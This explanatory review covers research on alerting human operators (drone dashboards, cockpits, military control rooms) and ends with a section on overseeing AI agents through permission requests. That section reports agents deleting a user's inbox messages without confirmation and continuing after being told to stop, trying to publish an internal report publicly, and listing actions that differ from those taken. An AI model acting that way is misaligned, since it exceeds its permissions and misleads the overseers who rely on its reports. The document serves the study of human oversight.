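In a detailed simulation of 90 minutes of fighting, the program for a battalion commander gave 73 alerts, or about eight every ten minutes. The researchers and their military advisers judged that it had caught every important situation and that fewer than 10% of its alerts were unwanted. The refinery guidance rates more than two alarms per ten minutes as poor in steady operation, though a battle is more like an emergency. The test did not measure whether commanders made better decisions, and the people who judged the alerts had helped develop the program.

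The intervals are based on the assumption that a person who has received an alert knows what it was about. A commander who missed the alert would hear nothing more about an unchanged threat for at least a minute and a half, which would be far too long for an operator who must land a drone within 40 seconds. The highlight-then-tone alert described earlier instead repeats the warning when the operator has not responded.

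### When one alert changes what the next should be

All of these methods evaluate each alert largely in isolation. But an alert about drone 2 also moves the operator's eyes away from drone 4, so it affects what the operator will know when the next problem arises. The operator may also notice drone 2's problem without an alert, while looking for something else. To compare an alert now with one in five seconds, a program has to predict how the situation and the operator's attention will change after each choice.

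A Markov decision process describes this kind of problem mathematically. It divides time into steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the program chooses an action. The state and the action determine how likely each next state is, and the program receives a reward, which is negative if something bad happens. The state must contain everything needed to predict what follows, so the program can ignore how it came about. The solution is the policy, or choice of action for every state, that makes the total expected reward as high as possible. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward one step away counts for 95% of its value, and one ten steps away for about 60%.

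Aviation already uses alerts calculated this way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The state in its vertical version includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, and the time until they are no longer safely separated horizontally. Engineers assign a very large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to each instruction to the pilot. They then calculate the policy backwards from the moment of a possible collision. They find the best action one step before it, use that result to find the best action two steps before, and so on.

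The resulting policy sometimes gives no alert in a dangerous situation. If two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, either could end up above the other. An early instruction to climb could turn out to be wrong, so it is better to wait briefly until the right direction is clear. A calculation that compared only alerting now with never alerting would leave out the option to wait. The policy also gives no instruction when a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending can prevent it.

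The older system, TCAS, uses many hand-written rules and began to give too many needless alerts as air traffic grew. Changing one rule could affect safety in ways that were hard to foresee. ACAS X still requires judgement, because people have to choose the penalties. Its developers spent 15 months adjusting the system and testing the results in simulation.

ACAS X allows for pilots who respond late, but its state does not include what the pilot has noticed. A program that decides which of 32 drone readings to highlight needs this information about its operator, because a highlight is useful only if the operator does not already know the reading.

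### A simulated operator

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, built a Markov decision process that includes the operator's knowledge. They used the dashboard with four drones and eight readings for each. The state consists of three lists with 32 entries each:

- the true value of every reading
- the value that the operator believes each reading has
- whether each icon is highlighted.

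An action is a choice of which icons to highlight, from none to all 32. At the start, the operator's beliefs are all correct and nothing is highlighted. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The simulator moves the drones forward by a fixed time, so some of the readings change.
2. The dashboard shows the highlights that the policy has chosen.
3. A gaze model, a program adapted to Wu and Feit's eye-tracking data, receives a picture of the dashboard and gives the probability that the operator will look at each icon next. The simulator draws one icon at random according to these probabilities.
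4. The operator's belief about that icon becomes correct. All other beliefs stay as they were.

If drone 2's rotor fails while the operator is looking at drone 4, the operator still believes that the rotor works. A highlight can correct this belief only indirectly, by making the operator more likely to glance at the rotor icon and see the failure.

After each step, the program receives the reward

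R = −Σ w × |true value − believed value| − H × number of highlights.

The first part adds a penalty for every wrong belief, multiplied by a weight w for the importance of the reading. A rotor has a weight of 100, and the distance to the drone's destination has a weight of 1. The second part adds a fixed penalty H for every highlight on the screen, because highlights take attention and may tire the operator. Klößner and colleagues set H to 500.

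### When does a highlight pay?

A working rotor has the value 1 and a failed one 0, so an operator who has not noticed the failure is wrong by 1. That error carries a penalty of 100 points per step, while a highlight carries a penalty of 500 points. A highlight is therefore worth giving only if it prevents enough error over later steps, with each later step discounted by 0.95.

Suppose the program highlights the rotor for one step and the operator looks at it immediately. The benefit depends on how long the operator would otherwise have remained unaware:

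| Steps of ignorance prevented | Loss avoided | Cost of the highlight | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 371 | 500 | −129 |
| 5 | 452 | 500 | −48 |
| 6 | 530 | 500 | +30 |
| 10 | 803 | 500 | +303 |

The highlight is worth giving if it prevents at least six steps of ignorance. If the operator doesn't look until the second step, the penalty is 500 + 475 = 975 points, and the highlight must prevent at least 15 steps of ignorance. A highlight is therefore much harder to justify when the operator is slow to notice it, even if it concerns the same failure.

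The calculation leaves out what else the operator could have looked at. An operator looking at the rotor isn't looking at another icon, so when several of their beliefs are wrong, highlighting the rotor may keep them from correcting another one. The program has to account for this too, but working out the best choice for every combination of readings, beliefs and highlights would take far too long.

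### Learning by trial and error

Klößner and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, as Hsu and colleagues had done for spoken messages. Their method, proximal policy optimization, starts with a policy that chooses highlights more or less at random. After each batch of simulated experience, it raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, because a large change based on a lucky batch could undo earlier improvements.

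The training used 20 million simulated steps, in which critical events often followed one another closely. No operator could sit through so many steps, and a half-trained policy would be dangerous in real operations. A simulator can also estimate where people would have looked with different highlights, while a recording of people at work shows only where they looked with the highlights they actually saw.

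The researchers describe the results qualitatively. The trained policy often highlighted critical events, such as a failed rotor, or readings about which the simulated operator was badly wrong. In their example, drone 3 ran into dangerous wind just as a failed rotor began working again, and the policy highlighted the rotor. The simulated operator looked at the wind reading first and then at the rotor, and the policy then removed the highlight. It left the wind unmarked, although the wind was still dangerous, because the operator already knew about it. A simple rule that highlights every critical reading for five seconds would have drawn attention to the wind unnecessarily.

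The example also shows a weakness in the reward. The formula treats an operator who thinks a working rotor has failed as being just as wrong as one who thinks a failed rotor is working. But the second mistake could destroy a drone, while the first might only cause an unnecessary landing. The interface highlighted the rotor's recovery and left the operator to find the dangerous wind without help. A designer could correct this by weighting dangers the operator has missed more heavily than recoveries.

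In other cases, the policy showed no highlight although one would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues do not report how often this happened or give a numerical comparison with a simple rule. They tested the policy only on simulated operators, so its effect on people is unknown.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a review of AI assistants that offer help unprompted, finds that the evidence on them comes mostly from constructed examples, replayed data and short simulations. One exception is *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), which tested a learned alerting policy on people who supervised a robot while doing another task. The robot explored more of its surroundings with the learned policy than with threshold-based alerts or no alerts, and the learned policy gave fewer alerts than the threshold did. Its alerts came mostly when the robot was unlikely to recover by itself.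 This is encouraging evidence that a learned policy can outperform a fixed rule with real operators, but it concerns progress on the task, not what people knew about the situation.

### Small changes can silence an alert

Klößner and colleagues point out that the policy's behaviour depends heavily on the gaze model and on the penalty for highlights. If the model underestimates the chance that the operator will look at a highlighted icon, the policy learns not to highlight icons. A high penalty has the same effect, while a low one produces highlights that distract the operator.

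A rough calculation shows how sensitive the decision is. Suppose drone 2's rotor stays broken and, without a highlight, every icon has the same 1-in-32 chance of receiving the next glance. Failing to see the rotor in the current step then leads to an expected loss of

100 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 31/32) ≈ 1,255 points.

A highlight for one step pays if it raises the chance of a glance enough:

(chance with the highlight − 1/32) × 1,255 > H.

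| Penalty for a highlight (H) | Lowest chance of a glance at which it pays |
|---|---|
| 300 | 27% |
| 500 | 43% |
| 600 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

In Wu and Feit's experiment, the share of gaze on a highlighted icon reached about 50% within a second. If the simulated operator has a 50% chance of looking, a highlight is worth giving when the penalty for highlighting is 500, but not when it is 600. Even at 500, the interface would leave the failed rotor unmarked if its gaze model wrongly predicted a 40% chance. An error of ten percentage points can decide whether the operator gets any help, which may be one reason for the missed highlights.

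More accurate gaze data could improve the model, but it would not determine the right penalty, which depends on how much a highlight tires or distracts an operator compared with how much harm a wrong belief does. The weights are also hard to set because the formula adds errors in different units. A battery level can be wrong by at most 1, while a speed can be wrong by 10, so equal weights would not make the two equally important. A designer could choose the penalty and weights by testing several policies on people, much as the developers of ACAS X adjusted theirs in simulation.

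### Correct readings are only the first level

The reward compares the operator's belief about each reading with the reading's current value, so it measures only perception, the first level of situation awareness. A simulated operator who knew all 32 readings would receive no penalty for wrong beliefs, even without understanding that drone 2 is too heavily loaded for the wind or that drone 4 is climbing into the same gust.

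Even for perception, the simulated operator performs better than real operators often do. A single glance always corrects its belief about a value, and it never forgets the value, although the value may become outdated. In contrast, the marine engineers described earlier looked at fault indicators without noticing that anything had changed, and people in DroneWorld forgot one problem when the next appeared. A policy trained on the simulated operator would remove a highlight after one glance, when a real operator might have missed the change and still need the highlight.

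The reward also doesn't account for whether the operator can still act. The penalty for an unnoticed rotor failure is 100 points per step, whether the operator has a minute left to land the drone or can no longer save it. Horvitz and Barry would give information no value if it could not change the decision, while Klößner and colleagues reward correct beliefs even when there is nothing to decide. A policy based on Horvitz and Barry's measure could leave an operator unprepared for the next emergency, while one based on Klößner and colleagues' reward could use the operator's attention on facts that come too late to matter.

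A reward could include a large penalty for a missed deadline and a smaller one for wrong beliefs. Klößner and colleagues also want to reward the operator's ability to predict what will happen, the third level of situation awareness. The program would then have to compare the operator's forecast with what the drones do next. Training it would require a simulated operator that makes forecasts from the readings, with the same mistakes people make. A model of where people look cannot produce such forecasts.

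## Can alerts be fitted to what each operator has noticed?

An alert about a failed rotor is useful if the operator has missed the failure, but needless if they saw it a second ago. Adaptive alerting tries to separate these cases by estimating what the operator has noticed or can handle. The overload model for aircraft supervision was one form of it, and learned highlighting policies are another. A more direct method tracks the operator's eyes, compares the value they last looked at with the current one, and alerts them if the difference stays large.

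### From a glance to an alert

Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, a preprint from 2021, built this method into a flight simulator. Whenever the pilot looks at an instrument, the program stores the value on display, and it assumes that the pilot believes this value until the next look. For each reading, it then calculates the awareness deviation:

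awareness deviation = 1 − exp(−|present value − value last seen| ÷ c).

The constant c is the gap that counts as large for that reading. The deviation is 0 when the value the pilot last saw is still current, and approaches 1 as the gap grows. It levels off because further growth matters little once the gap is already large for the task. If the deviation stays above 0.6 for a set delay, a computer voice names the reading, for example "altitude" or "speed".

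For speed, Schwerd and Schulte set c to 30 knots. Suppose the pilot last looked when the aircraft was flying at 300 knots:

| Present speed | Gap | Awareness deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 0 | 0 |
| 310 knots | 10 | 0.28 |
| 320 knots | 20 | 0.49 |
| 327.5 knots | 27.5 | 0.60 |
| 360 knots | 60 | 0.86 |
| 400 knots | 100 | 0.96 |

The deviation crosses the threshold at a gap of −30 × ln 0.4, or about 27.5 knots. If the speed stays above 327.5 knots for two seconds and the pilot hasn't looked at the instrument, the voice says "speed". A glance at the instrument resets the deviation to zero. A return to 300 knots also resets it, even if the pilot never knew that the speed had changed.

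The other readings had their own constants and delays:

| Reading | Constant c | Gap at the threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 200 feet | 183 feet | 2 s |
| Speed | 30 knots | 27.5 knots | 2 s |
| Route | 3,000 m | 2,750 m | 3 s |
| Warning or new message | 1 | Not yet seen | 5 s |

A warning is either on or off, so an unseen one counts as a gap of 1. This gives a deviation of 0.63, just over the threshold.

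The delay gives the pilot a chance to notice the change unprompted, but like a delay on a hospital alarm, it leaves less time to respond. In an emergency, it would be safer to calculate the delay from the deadline than to set it in advance.

### Ten pilots in a simulator

Schwerd and Schulte tested the alerts on ten men with 500 to 29,000 hours of flying experience, half of them professional pilots. After about an hour of training, each flew two half-hour sessions in a simulated jet without an autopilot. They had to hold a given altitude and speed and follow a route on a map that showed only the leg to the next waypoint. About 3.5 times a minute, a gust pushed the aircraft off its altitude or speed. Visibility was poor, so pilots could notice this only from the instruments. Each session also had two system warnings and five or six messages with new targets. The alerts were on only in the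 second session.

In the first session, pilots with a higher average awareness deviation flew less accurately. The correlation was 0.88 for altitude, 0.75 for speed and 0.65 for the route. Part of this correlation follows from the deviation formula, because a gust that pushes the aircraft far off its altitude increases both the error and the deviation until the pilot looks. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence for the measure than their size suggests.

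The next table shows the average time pilots took to look at the relevant display after a change, followed by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the times varied.

| Change | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 s ± 1.04 | 0.83 s ± 0.75 |
| Speed | 1.25 s ± 1.56 | 1.09 s ± 1.19 |
| Route | 1.01 s ± 1.84 | 1.70 s ± 2.74 |
| Warning | 3.96 s ± 11.86 | 1.23 s ± 0.94 |
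| Message | 7.93 s ± 22.49 | 3.18 s ± 3.45 |

For altitude and speed, the times fell only slightly on average but became significantly less variable. Alerts that wait two seconds should have this effect, because pilots usually looked sooner than that without help, so the alerts could shorten only the occasional long lapse.

The alerts probably contributed little to the faster response to warnings, although Schwerd and Schulte list it as one of the alerts' effects. An alert came only after a warning had gone unseen for five seconds. Response times to the 20 warnings in the second session varied so little that at most one warning can have gone unseen that long. A few very long lapses seem to have raised the first session's average, and practice or chance may explain why they did not recur.

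Pilots held their speed more accurately with the alerts (p = .0004). They also held their altitude more accurately and tracked their route less accurately, but these two differences could be due to chance (p = .084 and p = .11, respectively).

Schwerd and Schulte suggest two reasons why the route may have suffered. The alerts about speed and altitude may have drawn pilots away from the map, or pilots may have begun to ignore the route alert because it sometimes came when they were on course. The program checked only whether pilots had looked, not whether anything was wrong. For positions, they give the gap as the distance between two points. If the program compared the aircraft's present position with its position at the pilot's last look, an aircraft flying at 300 knots would cross the threshold in about 18 seconds, even if it were exactly on course.

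Most pilots found the alerts helpful and not distracting, but they gave low ratings for trust and for their understanding of the system. Nobody had told them what triggered an alert. Some said they could not see why an alert had come when their readings were within the limits, and they lost trust after a few such cases. Others thought a voice was too intrusive for a small deviation. Schwerd and Schulte also observed that the alerts increased stress in pilots who were already very busy.

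Every pilot flew without alerts first, so practice could explain why they tracked speed better with alerts. Practice should have improved route tracking too, which makes the decline in route tracking more worrying than the p-value alone suggests. The experiment also didn't compare adaptive alerts with a plain alarm. An alarm that sounded whenever the speed was more than 15 knots off target would have caught the same gusts. Adaptive alerting should produce fewer needless alerts than such an alarm, but the experiment cannot show whether it does, or whether pilots fly better as a result.

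Earlier systems of this kind had mixed results, according to Schwerd and Schulte. Fortmann and Mengeringhausen (2014) made neglected objects stand out on a map for people supervising several drones, who then detected malfunctions and intruders sooner. Lounis and colleagues (2020) compared pilots' gaze with a database of normal gaze and gave a spoken alert when a pilot neglected an instrument. The pilots looked where the alert directed them, but they flew no better and complained of false alerts.

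Lounis and colleagues thought their system needed data about the aircraft as well as the pilot's gaze. Awareness deviation includes such data, but it also needs to account for the task. A pilot who has just turned at a waypoint knows the heading has changed, so Schwerd and Schulte recommend a longer delay for predictable changes. In later work, *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* used a task analysis with eight fighter pilots to identify which information matters in each situation.

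Awareness deviation covers only perception, and the experiment did not ask pilots what they knew. The journal article *Triggering Cockpit Alerts Using an Eye-Tracking-Based Measure of Monitoring Performance* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2024) uses the more modest term "monitoring performance", which suits a measure of where pilots look better than "situation awareness" does.

### Guidance only after a miss

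Commanders in a military control room have more displays to watch than a pilot. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 students with military training protect a simulated convoy in hostile territory. The students followed drones, air strikes and communications on three wall displays and a table display. They could stop the convoy, change its route or send drones elsewhere. When something important changed, such as the loss of a drone, the main display gave a cue only if the student had not looked at the change within three seconds. The cue was a message, a colour change or a flashing red box.

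Each student did one session with this guidance and one without, in varying order. The score, from 0 to 100, combined the convoy's final condition (50%), the time taken (35%) and reports of late air strikes (15%). Students scored higher with guidance overall (p = .013). Those who had it in their second session did much better with it than without (p < .001), while those who had it first did about equally well in both sessions (p = .770).

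Jei and colleagues suggest that guidance may help most once people know the task. But the same pattern would appear if the effects of guidance and practice simply added together. If each is worth ten points, students who have guidance second score twenty points higher with it than without it, because they have also had practice by then. Students who have guidance first score the same in both sessions, because practice makes up for the lack of guidance in the second. The average over both orders is therefore the fairer estimate, and it favours guidance.

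The guidance did not reliably speed up decisions. The researchers twice took students away from the displays to do another task and timed their first decision after they returned. The median time for complex decisions was 11 seconds without guidance and 7 seconds with it. For simple decisions, it was 4 seconds without guidance and 5 seconds with it. Both differences could be due to chance.

88% of the students reported not noticing the cues. Jei and colleagues think information the students perceived unconsciously might have influenced their decisions. Students may also have taken the messages and flashing boxes for ordinary parts of the display. In the interviews, some said that a message about a lost drone had led them to move another one. One said that the messages made them feel "a little more secure and aware", but the experiment did not test what students knew about the situation.

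A commander who is looking at another display won't see a cue on the main one. Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, therefore added a beep and a spoken message to the visual cues. (C5ISR is a military abbreviation for command, communications and surveillance systems.) Thirty-five participants with military training did the convoy task once with visual cues alone and once with sound as well.

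Scores were about 8.8 points higher with sound (p = .049), but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers added and removed predictors until their statistical model fitted well, which tends to make the remaining effects appear more certain than they are. The model also treated each participant's two sessions as if they came from different people.

Participants noticed 64.3% of major events before any cue appeared when the cues included sound, compared with 45.8% when the cues were only visual. The sound cannot have drawn attention to these events, because it played only after a participant had missed an event. Jei and colleagues think it may have made participants more alert in general. The spoken messages may also have taught participants which events to look for.

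However, noticing more events did not lead to faster decisions. A cue also appeared if a participant saw an event but did not act on it immediately. Cues appeared about equally often with and without sound, so participants who heard the sound must have seen more events without acting on them at once. The researchers recommend that future systems suggest possible actions as well as point out the event.

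The experiment had no session without guidance, so it cannot show how much either version helps compared with none. The researchers collected SART ratings of situation awareness after each session but left them out of their analysis.

### Do novices need more alerts than experts?

An alert about a minefield may tell a novice that minefields matter, but an experienced soldier is probably already watching for them. Barnett and Ross (2008), in *Automated Feedback and Situation Awareness in Net-Centric C3*, tested alerts on both groups. Participants watched a simulated army map showing friendly and enemy units. In one session, a program called SHIELD sounded a chime and displayed a text box when, for example, a unit approached a minefield or crossed a boundary, and in the other session SHIELD was off. Every five minutes the map went blank, and participants answered SAGAT questions.

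In the first experiment, alerts made no significant difference to the scores of the 18 participants as a whole. The 12 students without military experience scored higher with alerts (p = .03), but the six soldiers did not. This does not prove that alerts affected the two groups differently, and a direct test of that difference was not significant (p = .11). With only six soldiers, the experiment could also have missed a benefit for them.

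The second experiment, with 15 students and 11 soldiers, did not repeat the finding. Barnett and Ross made the task harder and added pictures to the alerts. The average SAGAT score was 55.2 with alerts and 56.5 without, and military experience did not significantly change the effect. Alerts reduced mental workload from 55.0 to 50.3 on a 100-point scale, but when the researchers analysed the groups separately, the reduction was significant only for the soldiers.

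The questions may have missed some of what participants learned from the alerts. For instance, SHIELD might announce a new friendly unit when the question was about how many units had reached the objective. Participants also had nothing to do except watch the map. Barnett and Ross think alerts might help more when people have other work, as soldiers in the field do.

These experiments give little support to the plausible idea that novices need more alerts. In the convoy study, the benefit of guidance was clearest among people who had already practised, though practice itself may explain this. Giving experts fewer alerts based on either result would be risky, because even experts miss things when busy.

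### Letting operators set the conditions

A system can also let operators control which alerts they receive. SHIELD let users dismiss an alert, cancel it for the rest of a mission, or look it up in a log when they had more time. Barnett and Ross left these options out of their experiments to keep the task simple, so it is unclear whether the options help.

*An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that gives operators much more freedom. It is for people who send teams of robots into disaster areas, where the robots may be out of contact for long periods. An operator describes an unwanted situation and chooses how likely it must be to trigger an alert. For example, the operator could ask for an alert if there is at least a 30% chance that two robots will miss a planned meeting.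 The program uses the latest reports to simulate the rest of the mission many times and counts how often the robots miss each other.

Rare problems require a great many simulations. In one example, an operator left a condition out of a robot's instructions, so the robot could get stuck switching between exploring and trying to rescue a disabled robot. The estimated probability was 0.00015, which is about three cases in 20,000 simulations. To find such problems faster, the program can make the events that lead to them happen in every simulation, then correct for how rare those events are:

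probability of the problem = probability of the events × probability of the problem if they happen.

With this shortcut, 500 simulations gave a similar estimate of 0.00013. The estimate's accuracy depends on the program's assumptions about how often robots break down and rescues fail. The program can answer some questions without these assumptions. For example, if none of a robot's remaining instructions can take it to a disabled robot, and no other robot can bring it new instructions, the program can report to the operator with certainty that the first robot will not attempt the rescue.

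Al-Hussaini and colleagues tested the system only in simulation and left the choice of suitable probabilities to later work. Operators may struggle to choose them, since few people know whether they want an alert at a probability of 20% or 40%. Operators also cannot request an alert about a danger they haven't thought of.

Conditions set by the operator could still fill a gap in gaze-based alerting by defining which changes matter, since gaze suggests only whether the operator has already seen a change. The pilots in the simulator would not have heard route alerts while on course if the system had alerted them only to readings that were outside their limits and that the pilots had not looked at. Schwerd and Schulte deliberately left out such a check to observe how the gaze-based method behaved by itself.

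### Estimating awareness in a new operator

Awareness deviation applies the same rule to every operator. Other systems learn from recordings how gaze or bodily signals relate to awareness, and their predictions must also hold for operators who were not recorded.

In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with people performing chest compressions on a mannequin. An augmented-reality headset displayed the depth and speed of the compressions over their view of the room. After 30 to 40 seconds, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. The researchers rated each participant's awareness as good or poor based on their reaction and answers. Thirty people provided usable data from two trials each, and their awareness was poor in 24 of the 60 trials.

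The model predicted these ratings from seven seconds of eye movements before the incident. It was correct 83.0% of the time for people whose data was not used in training, compared with about 58% for always guessing "good". People with good awareness made longer and faster eye movements and spent less of their time looking at the virtual display. The 83% is uncertain because each test involved only six people and twelve trials, which the researchers divided into 180 overlapping samples.

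The result also depends on how common poor awareness is. The model identified about 85% of the poor samples and wrongly flagged about 18% of the good ones. If an operator's awareness were poor only 10% of the time, about a third of the model's warnings would be correct:

(0.1 × 0.85) ÷ (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.18) ≈ 0.34.

The model estimates whether an operator is likely to overlook an incident. Even a correct estimate would not identify what the operator had missed, so a dashboard could use it to decide whether to offer help, but not whether to mention drone 2 or drone 4. People also differ in how they stay aware. Qu and colleagues observed that some taller participants did so with few eye movements, possibly because they could see more at the edges of their view.

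Adding other sensors helps somewhat. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) recorded eye movements, brain waves, blood flow in the brain, heartbeat, breathing and sweating while 31 people did a simulated flying task. The simulation stopped twelve times for 18 yes-or-no questions about the situation. The table shows the share of variation in the scores that the models predicted in data withheld from training. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

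| Signals | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, in one model | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| All six, in separate models whose predictions were combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Brain waves and eye movements, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Eye movements alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

These figures do not show how well the models would work for new people, because the training data included every participant. The researchers also averaged each score over three successive stops to reduce noise, so neighbouring scores shared some answers. A withheld score could therefore share answers with scores used in training, which may have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

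Averaging over three stops also makes the scores slow, because the stops cover about six minutes of the task, while a drone operator may have to respond within 14 seconds. Smith and colleagues doubt that their predictions are accurate enough for real-time use. They suggest training or adjusting models for each person, but a new operator would then have to answer many questions before the system could be useful.

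In *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which objects on the road a driver was aware of, so that a car could warn only about the others. They combined gaze data with the properties of each object and with what is known about human vision and memory. Gaze data predicted awareness better when the model accounted for peripheral vision as well as the point where the driver was looking.

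### When gaze misleads the system

Mumaw and Billman warn in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that gaze is a limited guide to what a pilot knows and understands. Schwerd and Schulte's rule, like the simulated operator of Klößner and colleagues, assumes that a glance gives full knowledge and that people never forget. The rule would therefore give no alert to a pilot who looked at an instrument but missed the change, as some of the marine engineers did.

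A system could be more cautious by treating a glance as evidence rather than proof that the operator has noticed a problem. Suppose a glance at drone 2's rotor gives an 80% chance that the operator has noticed the failure. The remaining 20% chance of losing the drone would still justify a quiet reminder if the operator entered no command in the next few seconds.

The system can also make the opposite error and give a needless alert, which is usually less dangerous than a missing one. This happens when an operator knows about a change without having looked at it directly. They may have seen it from the corner of their eye, heard about it from a colleague or caused it themselves.

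The tracker may also assign a glance to the wrong reading. In the pilot study, its average error was about one degree, or 1.2 centimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away. Schwerd and Schulte had placed the instruments far apart, but in real cockpits they are close together, or one display combines several readings. On a drone dashboard with 32 icons, an error of this size could make the system record that the operator had seen the battery icon when they had looked at the rotor icon beside it.

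Operators cannot judge any of these errors if they don't know what triggers an alert. A pilot who hears "speed" while flying at the right speed may conclude that the system is broken, when it has only detected that the pilot hasn't checked the speed for a while. Schwerd and Schulte recommend training pilots to understand the trigger. The display could also show the old and new values side by side, such as "300 → 340". This would show the pilot what had changed, much as the arrows did for people returning to the ship's controls, without taking any speaking time.

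But operators who know what triggers an alert may change their behaviour to avoid it. Schwerd and Schulte note that participants in most laboratory studies, including theirs, are not told how the system adapts, whereas anyone using it in a real cockpit would learn this in training. A pilot who knows that a glance prevents an alert might look briefly at every instrument just to keep the spoken alerts from playing. The awareness deviation would then stay low even if the pilot took in very little.

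Another pilot might stop checking the instruments and wait for the voice. The SHIELD participants rated their agreement with the statement that they had left it to the program to look for certain unsafe situations. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), the average was 2.8 in the first experiment and 2.5 in the second, so opinion was divided after only a quarter of an hour with the alerts. An operator who relied on the alerts for months might leave much more of this checking to the program, and would be poorly prepared if the eye tracker failed. To test this, researchers would have to explain the trigger to operators, let them work with it for weeks, and occasionally either ask about a reading they had just glanced at or switch the alerts off without warning in a simulator.

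## What is known about alerts for people who oversee AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task, such as changing software or booking a trip. Its operator is usually the person who gave it the task, and the typical alert is a message asking permission for the next step. Most research on how people handle these messages dates from 2026, so there is much less evidence than for alerts from cars, aircraft or hospital monitors.

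### What counts as human oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate effort to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By this definition, a person who reads every request but approves them all, including dangerous ones, is not providing effective oversight.

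In real-time oversight, people can stop or change a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report about one patient. Systemic oversight works over days or weeks. For example, a designer may notice accuracy slipping across many patients and retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues add compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

A developer who reviews an agent's finished code before accepting it can still keep errors out of the product. But this review comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a file or sending a password to a stranger. Preventing those actions requires an alert while the agent is working.

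The take-over requests in cars and drones are examples of what Gaube and colleagues call handover. A request for approval instead requires error detection, because the agent is ready to continue and the operator has to work out whether its next step is a mistake.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against relying on the system too much, and override, reverse or disregard its results. The article also requires suitable interface tools, including a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. It does not specify when alerts should come or how many one person can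 handle.

An agent may not stop when its user tells it to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and continued when told to stop.

These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists Article 14 among the affected parts of the Act. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim of the delay was to give companies access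 to the necessary technical standards before the duties apply. Ordinary coding assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not cover most of the agents in the studies below.

### How an agent differs from a drone

Most of an AI agent's state is text, so an overseer can't check it at a glance the way a drone operator checks a battery level. Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's written reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and the content it produces. An agent can generate all this faster than a person can read it. It may also work for a long time between stops. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, but one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

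Many of an agent's errors do not cross any numerical threshold. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Publishing a file is an ordinary action, and it was wrong here only because of the file's contents and destination.

The agent's own account of its actions can also be wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use commercial agents and found that a frequent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action taken. In one case, the list showed a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July, so an operator who read only the list would have had no reason to intervene.

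Approval requests often show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Such a request resembles an underspecified alert, except that the operator cannot fill in what is missing from what they already know. The study found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports it examined. In 80 cases, the agent had permission to act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

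An agent that has asked for approval also waits for an answer, whereas a drone keeps drifting while its operator thinks. The agent's operator can take as long as necessary, but is under pressure because the work has stopped. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If the operator lets the agent run without asking, they again have a deadline, because they must notice a mistake and stop the agent before the damage occurs.

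### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so neither figure proves that people approve carelessly.

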